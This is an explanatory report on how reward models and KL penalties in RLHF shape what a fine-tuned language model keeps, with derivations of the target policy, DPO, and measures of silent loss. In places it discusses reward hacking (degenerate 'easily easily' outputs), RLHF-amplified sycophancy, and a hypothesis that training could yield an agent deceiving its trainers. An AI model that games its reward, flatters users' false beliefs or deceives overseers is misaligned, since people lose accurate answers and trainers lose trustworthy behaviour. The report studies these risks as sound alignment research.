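# How Reward Models and KL Penalties Decide What a Fine-Tuned Language Model Keeps From Its Base Model

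## What are the reward model and the KL penalty for?

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a narrower goal than its original one. In one widely used form, developers train the model to maximize the score of its responses minus a penalty for differing from an earlier, frozen version of the model. The score often comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between responses. The penalty is a KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Together, the score and the penalty determine how much the model keeps from the earlier version, including its skills, the range of its answers, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, its refusals, and whether a person can follow its reasoning.

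A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over possible responses to any prompt. Saying that a model "can write a sonnet" or "refuses to help with a burglary" therefore describes how much probability it gives to certain responses, and fine-tuning shifts probability among them. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model using scores for the responses it generates, and the model being trained is called the policy.

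### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a fully fine-tuned model, gives the name and the dates of office in two sentences and stops.

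The standard way to fine-tune a base model took shape in 2022 with OpenAI's InstructGPT. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses (about 10,000 for InstructGPT). Next, developers collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them, for which OpenAI used 33,000 prompts. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which used 31,000 prompts. The model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. This is called on-policy training because the responses come from the current policy rather than a fixed dataset.

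Recipes have grown since. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts. Lambert describes how, by 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models for different domains and then distilling them into one. Each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so "the earlier model" can refer to any of several models.

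### What comparisons can and cannot teach

People are poor at giving absolute scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers differed from one another and their scores drifted as the model changed. The researchers then asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations instead. Even then, two labellers choosing the most positive text agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

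The usual method now takes pairs and fits them with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice. The reward model r gives each response one number, and the difference between two numbers fixes the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

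loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The update raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the constant could vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit. The comparisons therefore determine only score differences between responses to the same prompt. A 4 for a poem and a 1 for a proof do not mean that the poem is better, and the model can learn as readily from a pair of bad responses as from a pair of good ones. The network shares its weights across prompts, so it will produce some overall score level for each, but the data do not determine that level. Developers have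 to choose the zero themselves. For InstructGPT, they shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

The reward model can't learn from comparisons about a property that hardly varied within the pairs, or that the people choosing didn't notice. Its score may still change with that property because of something the network happened to pick up, but the change doesn't reflect a preference people expressed.

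Some tasks allow a verifiable reward instead, where a program checks whether the final answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. This avoids the mistakes of a learned scorer, and developers now rely on it heavily to train models that reason at length in mathematics and programming. But a program that compares only final answers gives a correct result the same reward whether it follows a clear derivation or a page of gibberish.

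### Measuring and pricing the distance

For two distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of log P − log Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a prompt with two possible responses, A and B. The frozen model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. Response A has become 1.8 times as likely, which counts as ln 1.8 = 0.59 nats. Response B has become five times less likely, which counts as ln 0.2 = −1.61. Weighted by how often the policy now produces each, the divergence is

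0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 ≈ 0.37 nats.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The reverse KL, KL(policy‖reference), averages over the policy's responses. Averaging over the frozen model's responses instead gives the forward KL, KL(reference‖policy), which is 0.51 nats in this example. The two differ greatly when the policy stops producing a response. As the policy's probability of B falls from 0.1 towards zero, the forward KL grows without limit, but the reverse KL never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), because a policy that no longer produces B contributes no samples of B to the average.

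Fine-tuning ordinarily uses the reverse KL, partly for convenience. As Lambert explains in his chapter on regularisation, it takes only a sample from the policy and the log-probabilities that the two models assign to it. The full objective is

expected reward − β × KL(policy‖reference).

The KL coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence from the reference model. Suppose that A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and the reference model chooses each half the time. Staying at 50/50 gives an average reward of 0.5 with no penalty. Moving to 90/10 raises the average reward to 0.9 but adds a penalty of 0.37β. The net value of the move is 0.86 at β = 0.1, well above 0.5, but it falls to 0.16 at β = 2, where the policy does better to stay closer to 50/50. The policy that maximizes reward minus penalty has an exact formula, which reweights the reference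 model's probabilities by the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence. Their targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, over continuations of only 24 tokens. At 10 nats, the policy's responses are, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the model it started from. Researchers call the total divergence that a policy may use, or has used, its KL budget.

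### Which earlier model?

The KL penalty is measured against a frozen reference model, which is often not the base model. Lambert says the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model produced by SFT, and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. InstructGPT used the SFT model. As early as 2019, Ziegler and colleagues modified GPT-2 before using it as the reference. For the two style tasks, they fine-tuned it on a collection of books. In every experiment, they also lowered its sampling temperature, which concentrates probability on the more likely tokens.

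The penalty therefore preserves the reference model's behaviour, including any changes SFT made. Suppose a base model gave some style of answer 20% of the time and SFT cut this to 1%. The penalty then pulls the model towards the 1% rate and discourages any update that would bring the style back. Finding out what a finished model has kept from its base model requires measuring both models, because a small KL divergence in the last stage doesn't rule out large changes in earlier stages.

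### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty is older than large language models. It was already used in KL-control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied KL-control to pretrained sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a small network on 30,000 songs, kept a frozen copy, and then rewarded a second copy for following hand-written rules of melody while penalising it for diverging from the frozen one. Excessively repeated notes fell from 63% of all notes to almost none. When a version was trained on the rules alone, the frozen network came to give its notes an average probability of about 0.026, which is what notes chosen at random from the 38 available actions would get. Listeners preferred the penalised models' melodies to those of the original network.

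In their second experiment, on drug-like molecules, Jaques and colleagues had to add rules to stop the model from exploiting the reward with outputs such as long chains of carbon atoms. The proportion of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but a standard measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. That measure was part of the reward, but the other terms favored simpler molecules.

Ziegler and colleagues then applied the method to language models, using a reward learned from human choices and a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. InstructGPT also used the penalty. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used it in 2026, though some developers, especially of reasoning models, leave it out.

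### Three jobs for one number

The argument for the KL penalty is that it keeps the fine-tuned model's responses in the range where the reward model is accurate, prevents the model from collapsing onto a few responses, and preserves the base model's abilities.

Practitioners most often justify the KL penalty by saying that it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. A reward model learns from a particular population of responses, usually samples from the reference model or something near it, and its scores are unreliable far from that population. A policy that maximises the score will find responses that the reward model rates too highly. This leads to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising after real quality has begun to fall. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a sentiment model without the penalty, using a classifier of product reviews as the reward, it produced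 strings such as "easily easily easily" instead of sentences. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness also produced gibberish, so the penalty had worked by keeping the output close to real text.

A coding error in the same project shows how limited that protection is. It reversed the sign of the reward, while the penalty still pulled the model towards natural language. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon responded to every prompt with fluent, sexually explicit text. The penalty kept the text close to English but did not ensure that the reward was right.

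Diversity collapse, the concentration of probability on a few of the good responses a model could give, can happen even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that if one response scores 1.00 and another 0.99, a policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the first. They note that a full distribution lets users measure the model's uncertainty and that the single most likely output is often a poor one, though they grant that there is some case for wanting only the best answer in tasks such as translation and summarisation. With a KL penalty, moving the last few per cent of probability onto the top response would increase the penalty by more than it increased the expected reward, so some spread remains. How much remains depends on β and the reference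 model, so diversity collapse is a matter of degree.

The original purpose of the KL penalty was to preserve abilities. Jaques and colleagues wanted to keep what their network had learned from real songs because they knew that the rules of melody they used as a reward were incomplete. Preservation matters more for a general-purpose language model, because any one reward covers very little of what the model can do. Losing abilities that the new training did not target is usually called forgetting. InstructGPT's scores on public language benchmarks fell despite a KL penalty, so OpenAI added a term to the objective that rewarded the policy for predicting pretraining text. One likely reason for the decline is that developers compute the penalty only on responses to training prompts, so it doesn't penalize drift on other prompts.

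One coefficient is unlikely to do all three jobs well. A weak reward model calls for a high β, which also limits the improvement that training is meant to produce. And at any β, the penalty is the same for a change people would welcome and one they would regret, if both add the same number of nats to the KL divergence.

### Silent loss

A wanted property can therefore decline while the reward, the KL divergence and the evaluations that developers watch all look normal, which this report calls silent loss. The summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues come close to an early case. With the penalty in place, reinforcement learning produced summaries that labellers preferred to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But when the researchers counted overlapping text, they found that the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time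 on Reddit posts and 98% on news, whereas before reinforcement learning it had mostly written its own. Neither the reward nor the preference figures would have shown this change. Copying made nearly all the summaries accurate, so whether the change was a loss depends on what one wanted from a summary.

Five properties are especially exposed to this kind of decline:

- **Skills** that the training prompts do not exercise.
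- **Diversity**, the range of good answers a model gives when asked the same thing repeatedly. A score for one response at a time cannot register it.
- **Calibration**, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model can lose it with no change in its accuracy.
- **Refusals** of harmful requests, which may hardly feature in training on mathematics or code.
- **Readable reasoning**, the property that a person can follow the steps a model writes before its answer. A check on the final answer ignores it.

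## What model does the combined objective aim at?

For any prompt, exactly one policy maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. The same formula predicts what happens to any property of the responses, including those nobody considered when collecting comparisons.

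### Deriving the target

Fix one prompt. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y, ref(y) for the reference model's, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is an average over the policy's own responses:

average of [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), both terms fit inside one logarithm:

−β × average of log( π(y) / [ ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The values in the inner brackets don't generally add up to one over all responses, so they don't form a probability distribution. Let Z be their sum. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the target:

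target(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting the target back into the objective gives

objective = β log Z − β × KL(policy‖target).

Z depends only on the reference model, the reward and β, so the policy cannot change it. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore reaches its maximum, β log Z, only when the policy equals the target. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this without calculus, using only the fact above about KL divergence. The proof requires Z to be finite, which is true whenever the rewards have an upper limit. The formula was already known in control theory in the 2000s, and according to Dymetman, language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

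The penalty in the original objective measures how far the policy is from the reference model, while the divergence in the last equation measures how far it is from the target. Maximising reward minus penalty is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence to the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that the gradients match too, so following the objective's gradient moves the policy towards the target.

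In the earlier example, the reference model chooses A and B equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 2, the weights are exp(0.5) = 1.65 for A and 1 for B, so the target gives A a probability of 62%. The objective is 0.56 at this target, compared with 0.50 for staying at 50/50 and 0.16 for moving to 90/10. At β = 0.1, A's weight is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the target gives A a probability of 99.995%.

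*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this kind of training as preserving the base policy while tilting it exponentially by the reward. The target preserves the base policy only in the sense that exactly the same responses have nonzero probability. A factor of 22,000 can still leave a response with so little probability that no user will ever see it.

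### What happens to a property

Let A now be any property that a response either has or lacks, such as containing a joke. Add up the target's probabilities for the responses with A and divide by the total for the responses without it. Z cancels, leaving the odds of A as a ratio of two sums of ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Each sum equals the reference model's probability of that group multiplied by the group's average of exp(r/β). So

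new odds of A = old odds of A × (average of exp(r/β) among responses with A) / (average of exp(r/β) among responses without A),

where both averages are over the reference model's responses. If the averages match, the property keeps its frequency. If they differ, the group with the higher average gains.

Suppose a reference model hedges, or expresses doubt, in 60% of its answers to some question, and the reward model scores confident answers 0.2 higher. The odds of hedging start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the rule multiplies them by exp(−0.2/β).

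| β | Factor on the odds of hedging | Hedged answers in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 0.018 | 2.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.000045 | 0.007% |

At β = 0.02, about one answer in 15,000 still expresses doubt, even though a score difference of 0.2 is a mild preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it means that people choose the confident answer 55% of the time. The target model multiplies the base model's relative odds of two answers by exp of the score difference divided by β. This factor equals the odds that people prefer one answer to the other, raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 the power is ten, so a 55% preference multiplies the odds of the confident answer by about 7.4.

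Hedging can decline even if the reward model gives hedged and confident answers with the same content the same score. Suppose it adds 0.2 to the score of any answer containing a worked example, and that 80% of the reference model's confident answers contain one but only 50% of its hedged answers do. At β = 0.1, hedging falls to 51%, from 60% in the reference model. Lowering β further brings it closer to 48%, which is the proportion of hedged answers among the reference model's answers with worked examples. In general, as β approaches zero, the frequency of any property approaches its frequency among the reference model's top-scoring answers.

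The rule averages exponentials, so a few very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose every hedged answer scores 0, while 90% of confident answers score −0.1 and the other 10% score 0.5. Confident answers then average −0.04, slightly worse than hedged ones. At β = 1, hedging rises from 60% to 60.5%. At β = 0.1, it falls to 9% because the few high-scoring confident answers outweigh the rest. Comparing average scores can therefore predict the wrong direction when β is small.

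Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an equivalent rule and apply it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In their version, if a property has frequency p in the reference model, its frequency changes by p(1 − p) times the gap between the two averages, divided by the overall average. When the reward differences are small compared with β, this change is approximately p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward, divided by β. For the hedging example at β = 1, the approximation gives a fall of 4.8 percentage points, close to the exact figure of 4.9. At β = 0.02, it gives an impossible fall of 240 points.

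Shapira and colleagues also infer that sycophancy will hardly increase when the reference model already strongly favors the correct answer, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This holds for moderate reward differences, but when β is small, a property that is rare in the reference model can become common in the target. For example, if one in a thousand of the reference model's answers agrees with the user and agreement scores 0.2 higher, 96% of the target's answers agree at β = 0.02.

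To test the predicted direction, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user states or suggests something false. For each, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled several answers per prompt from an instruction-tuned model and kept the highest-scoring one (best-of-N sampling). As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This supports the direction of the change the rule predicts but doesn't test its size, because best-of-N weights answers by their reward rank instead of by an exponential of the reward.

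### Only reward divided by β matters

The reward enters the target only through r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the target as dividing β by ten. Two reward models can rank all answers in the same order and still lead to very different policies at the same β. If one scores confident answers 0.2 higher than hedged ones and the other scores them 0.4 higher, the target at β = 0.1 hedges 17% of the time with the first and 2.7% with the second. Readers therefore need the scale of the reward as well as β to judge how strongly the penalty holds the policy back.

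The scale of a reward model fitted to comparisons depends partly on how consistently people choose. If labellers prefer the confident answer 60% of the time instead of 55%, perhaps because their instructions are clearer, the fitted score difference doubles to about 0.4. The target then hedges about 2.5% of the time, even though β and the direction of the labellers' preference have not changed.

The scale of a verifiable reward is a convention, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference model answers a problem correctly 1% of the time, the target at β = 0.1 is correct 99.6% of the time. All correct answers get the same reward, so the target keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among them. Its correct answers are therefore as readable, on average, as the reference model's correct answers. They may be less readable than the reference model's answers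 overall if that model's clearest derivations tended to be wrong.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as the result of Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs using evidence. The reference model is the prior, the distribution before the update. The factor exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence for each response, and the target is the posterior, the distribution after the update.

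The analogy is exact for some rewards, such as the logarithm of the probability that a reader approves a response as inoffensive. At β = 1, the target is then the distribution of the reference model's responses, given that a reader has approved them. A response with a 90% chance of approval gains a factor of nine over one with a 10% chance. At β = 0.5 the factor is 81, as if two independent readers had both approved the response, and at β = 0.1 it is as if ten had. A low β therefore counts the same evidence many times. In the hedging example, counting a 55% preference ten times reduced the share of hedged answers from 60% to 17%.

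Korbak and colleagues use this reading to separate the choice of target from the method of reaching it. The exponential of a reward is one way to define the target. For a chatbot that must never swear, developers could instead set the probability of every response containing a swear word to zero and rescale the rest, which keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. They could approach that target by training the model or by discarding unacceptable samples when it is in use. This separation also suggests two possible causes when a wanted property disappears. The target may lack the property, or training may have missed the target. Longer or better training can help only in the second case.

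They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Maximising reward without a penalty makes models degenerate, whereas methods that minimise divergence from a target without using reinforcement learning work well. They therefore attribute the success of KL-penalised training to the divergence. But describing KL-penalised training as reinforcement learning is mathematically equivalent to describing it as divergence minimisation, so the argument is about which description is more useful, and no experiment on KL-penalised training alone could settle it.

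The paper acknowledges its limits. It takes the reward model as given, although the people who supply the comparisons may not represent anyone else. It describes the Bayesian proposal as preliminary and of little help in choosing settings such as β. It also leaves unexplained Bai and colleagues' 2022 finding that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The targets for different values of β follow such a curve if the reference model's rewards are normally distributed, but this doesn't explain why the unfinished policies within a single training run should lie on a similar curve.

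### Does training condition a predictive model?

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) build a larger hypothesis on this result. They suggest that a pretrained language model may be a predictive model of the world, one that predicts what text would turn up given how people collected its training data. A prompt then acts as a condition, and the model predicts what would follow if that text had appeared. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" holds that reinforcement learning from human feedback also leaves a predictive model in place and only changes what it conditions on, so a model trained to be helpful would be predicting helpful text. They worry that training might instead produce an agent that pursues reward or some other goal, possibly while deceiving its trainers.

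They call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain". The target with a KL penalty is a Bayesian update of the reference model, which supports the hypothesis, and they think the penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis hold if practice matched the theory. But a predictive model must already be able to represent people who plan and pursue goals, and training could repurpose that ability to choose the model's own outputs and discard the rest of the model. An agent with a simple goal that works out what earns reward might also be easier for a network to represent than a complicated condition.

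Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward may not determine the condition. Hubinger and colleagues note that high scores for helpfulness fit both "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful". Both could produce the same responses to the training prompts but different responses to other prompts. To make the condition more predictable, they suggest using the logarithm of a human's probability estimate as the reward, as in the inoffensiveness example, or at least bounding the reward to limit the size of the update.

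The mathematics doesn't determine whether training produces the predictive model or the agent. It fixes only the probabilities of responses to the training prompts, and two networks with identical probabilities there could compute them in different ways and behave differently on new prompts. As evidence that real training departs from the theory, Hubinger and colleagues note that fine-tuned models often settle on one successful kind of answer, which they say shouldn't happen at the exact optimum. That evidence now looks weaker, because GX-Chen and colleagues show that the exact optimum can itself be highly concentrated. Any conditioning also starts from the reference model, which SFT has usually changed already.

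### The same target without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, obtained it by solving the target formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log( target(y) / ref(y) ) + β log Z

Z is expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only reward differences, and the β log Z term is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it cancels. The predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response becomes

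σ( β log( π(chosen) / ref(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / ref(rejected) ) ),

with the policy π now standing in for the target. Training uses the ordinary reward-model loss, with β log(π/ref) in place of the score. The policy and the reference model together act as the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt.

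The property-odds rule therefore applies to DPO too. If people prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, the fitted reward difference is one point, and at β = 0.1 the policy must multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the other by 22,000. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would aim at the same factor. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than the standard reinforcement learning method and matched or improved response quality in summarisation and dialogue.

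The equivalence assumes enough comparisons to determine preferences among all the responses the reference model might give. Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, and the loss constrains only those. Halving the probability of the chosen response while cutting the rejected one to a tenth of its original value lowers the loss, because the relative odds rise fivefold. The probability lost by both goes to responses that nobody compared. If a dataset records a single choice for a pair, the loss keeps falling as the relative odds grow towards infinity, so β alone no longer sets a stopping point. With a separate reward model, the scores are fixed and finite by the time the policy trains on them.

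### How far training gets

When β is small, a policy can come close to the maximum of the objective and still be far from the target. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states as a lemma that the objective falls short of its maximum by β × KL(policy‖target), which also follows from the derivation above. In the hedging example at β = 0.02, the target hedges 0.007% of the time. A policy that still hedges 5% of the time, about 700 times as often, falls short by only 0.006 and has already made 94% of the possible gain. Its training curve would look nearly flat. Further training might therefore remove a property that is still present when training stops.

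Sampling creates another gap between the trained policy and the target, because on-policy training can reinforce only responses that the policy produces. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent response with a probability of one in a million, and the reward model scores it one point above every other response. At β = 0.05, the target gives that response a probability of 99.8%. A run that draws 16 samples for the prompt has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of producing it, so the policy will probably never approach the target unless training on other prompts makes the response more likely.

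The derivation also assumes that the policy can set the probability of each response separately for each prompt. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts and responses, so raising one response's probability changes others, and the network may be unable to represent the exact target. The formula still defines a target for prompts outside the training set, but no training step optimizes the policy towards it.

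Finally, the training algorithm may optimise a slightly different objective from the one in the derivation. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) leaves such details out of its analysis but notes that many common methods only approximate the exact objective. One of these methods is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) explains that the gradient of GRPO's penalty differs from that of the KL divergence in the formula, so GRPO could settle on a different policy even with unlimited samples.

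## How much can a property change while the KL divergence stays small?

The target formula predicts how a property changes when the reward and β are known. Training logs usually include only the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model at each step. A divergence of 0.105 nats is enough to remove a behaviour that appears in one in ten of the reference model's responses. The logged figure may be far smaller if developers average the divergence over prompts or tokens.

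### Splitting the divergence by property

Take one prompt and any property that a response either has or lacks. Let q be the fraction of the reference model's responses with the property, and z the policy's fraction. The probability of a response with the property is then z (or q, for the reference model) multiplied by its probability within the group of responses that have it. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and averaging over the policy's responses gives

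KL(policy‖reference) = z ln(z/q) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − q))
  + z × KL(policy‖reference, among responses with the property)
  + (1 − z) × KL(policy‖reference, among responses without it).

The top line depends only on how often the property occurs, so we call it the frequency term. The other two lines measure how much the policy has rearranged probability inside each group. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this split for correctness, to design a penalty that covers only the correct responses. The algebra is the same for other properties, such as whether a response is a refusal or a joke.

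None of the three terms can be negative, so the frequency term is the smallest KL divergence that a change from q to z can produce on that prompt. A policy reaches this minimum if it multiplies the probability of every response with the property by one factor and the probability of every other response by another.

In the earlier hedging example, hedging fell from 60% to 17% at β = 0.1. This change in frequency accounts for the entire KL divergence of 0.39 nats, because nothing changed within the hedged or confident groups. In the variant that rewarded worked examples instead, hedging fell only to 51%, and the total divergence was 0.245 nats. The change in hedging accounts for 0.018 nats, and the rest comes from worked examples becoming more common among both hedged and confident answers. If we instead measure how often answers contain a worked example, which rose from 62% to 92%, that change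 accounts for all 0.245 nats.

A large divergence doesn't show that any particular property has changed. If a policy opens every response with a greeting that the reference model used once in a thousand responses, the greeting adds 6.9 nats to the divergence, but the policy's refusals may not have changed at all.

### Removing a behaviour and making it universal

If the policy drops a behaviour completely, z is 0 and the change in frequency contributes −ln(1 − q) to the KL divergence. If every response comes to have the behaviour, the change contributes −ln q. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the same expression for sampling until a response scores above a threshold. The divergence is ln(1/w), where w is the probability that a single sample succeeds. If 10% of the base model's responses have a behaviour, redrawing until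 a response lacks it gives w = 0.9 and a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105.

| Frequency in the reference model | Nats to remove it | Nats to make it universal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0045% | 0.000045 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.010 |

The top row also applies to a single response. Raising a response's probability from 0.000045 to 1 requires a KL divergence of 10 nats, the amount that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for positive sentiment.

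The reverse KL penalty for removing an uncommon behaviour is very small. Removing a behaviour that appears in 10% of responses produces a KL divergence of 0.105 nats, which adds 0.0105 to the penalty at β = 0.1. If responses without the behaviour score just over 0.105 higher on average than responses with it, a policy that never shows it has a higher penalised reward than the reference model. Removing many rare behaviours together also adds little to the penalty. A hundred behaviours that each appear in 0.1% of responses, with no overlap, make up 10% of the total, so removing all of them also produces a divergence of 0.105 nats.

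Forward KL has a different frequency cost:

q ln(q/z) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − z)).

For a behaviour that starts at 10%, the two directions compare as follows.

| New frequency | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.071 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.37 |
| One in a million | 0.105 | 1.06 |
| Never | 0.105 | Infinite |

The penalty is infinite only when the probability is exactly zero, so it doesn't rule out very small probabilities. Each further tenfold reduction adds about 0.23 nats, and a large enough reward will outweigh several such increases.

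The two KL directions still leave very different amounts of a behaviour at the optimum. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives the best achievable frequency under each direction when the reward is 1 or 0. If only responses without our 10% behaviour earn the reward of 1, and β is 0.1, the behaviour remains in about five responses per million with a reverse KL penalty and in 0.9% of responses with a forward one. Lowering β tenfold cuts the forward figure roughly tenfold, to 0.1%, whereas the reverse figure shrinks exponentially in 1/β and is practically zero.

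### Averaging over prompts

The divergences above are each for a single prompt. Training averages the divergence over many prompts, and this average can be small even if the policy completely loses a behaviour on some of them. Suppose the reference model shows a behaviour 99% of the time on every prompt, and the policy never shows it on one prompt in a thousand but is otherwise unchanged. The divergence is 4.6 nats on the affected prompt and 0.0046 nats on average. The average would be about the same if the behaviour fell from 99% to 97.9% on every prompt. If the behaviour is refusal, these outcomes are very different, because in the first case there is a kind of request that the model now always fulfils.

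The penalty in the objective doesn't distinguish them either, because it is β times this average. At β = 0.1, losing the property completely on one prompt in a thousand subtracts 0.00046 from the objective.

The penalty also doesn't measure divergence on prompts that aren't used in training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, attribute forgetting in vision-language models to this omission. Training on a new task usually penalises divergence on that task's prompts, but forgetting depends on divergence on prompts from earlier tasks. They argue that divergence on the new prompts is a good proxy for divergence on the old ones only when the two sets are sufficiently similar. A low KL divergence on mathematics prompts therefore does not by itself show that the model has changed little on other tasks.

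### Per token or per response?

Published figures also differ in whether they give the divergence per token or over a whole response. The divergence over a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this chain rule to bound how far two policies can drift apart as responses get longer. Even a small average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens. The 10 nats in Ziegler and colleagues' work was for 24-token continuations, which is an average of about 0.42 nats per token.

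A per-token average also hides where the change occurred. Suppose the first token of a response determines whether the model refuses, and the refusal rate falls from 99% to zero. This change adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence at that token. If the two models' predictions are identical after that, the average over a 1,000-token response is 0.0046 nats per token. If the change occurs on only one prompt in a thousand, and responses are equally long, the average over all prompts and tokens is 0.0000046 nats.

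Real training does concentrate its changes in this way, at least in mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with reinforcement learning and their base models at every position in the trained models' responses. It used a symmetric variant of KL divergence that cannot exceed ln 2. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, more than 83% of positions had almost no divergence after training with DAPO, a method without a KL penalty, and over 98% had almost none after training with SimpleRL, a more constrained method. Divergence was highest on average near the start of a response and rose slightly again towards the end.

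The team then swapped tokens between the models. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's choices into the base model's responses progressively recovered the gain in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small fraction of the base model's choices into the trained model's responses returned accuracy to the base level. A few tokens therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The reward targeted this improvement, but a few tokens could account for a loss just as well. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions in the team's comparison, so the same per-token average may reflect different patterns of change after different kinds of training.

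One way to look for such patterns is to average the divergence over selected tokens. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes doing this separately for tokens in supported and unsupported factual claims, using forward KL on the base model's responses and reverse KL on the policy's.

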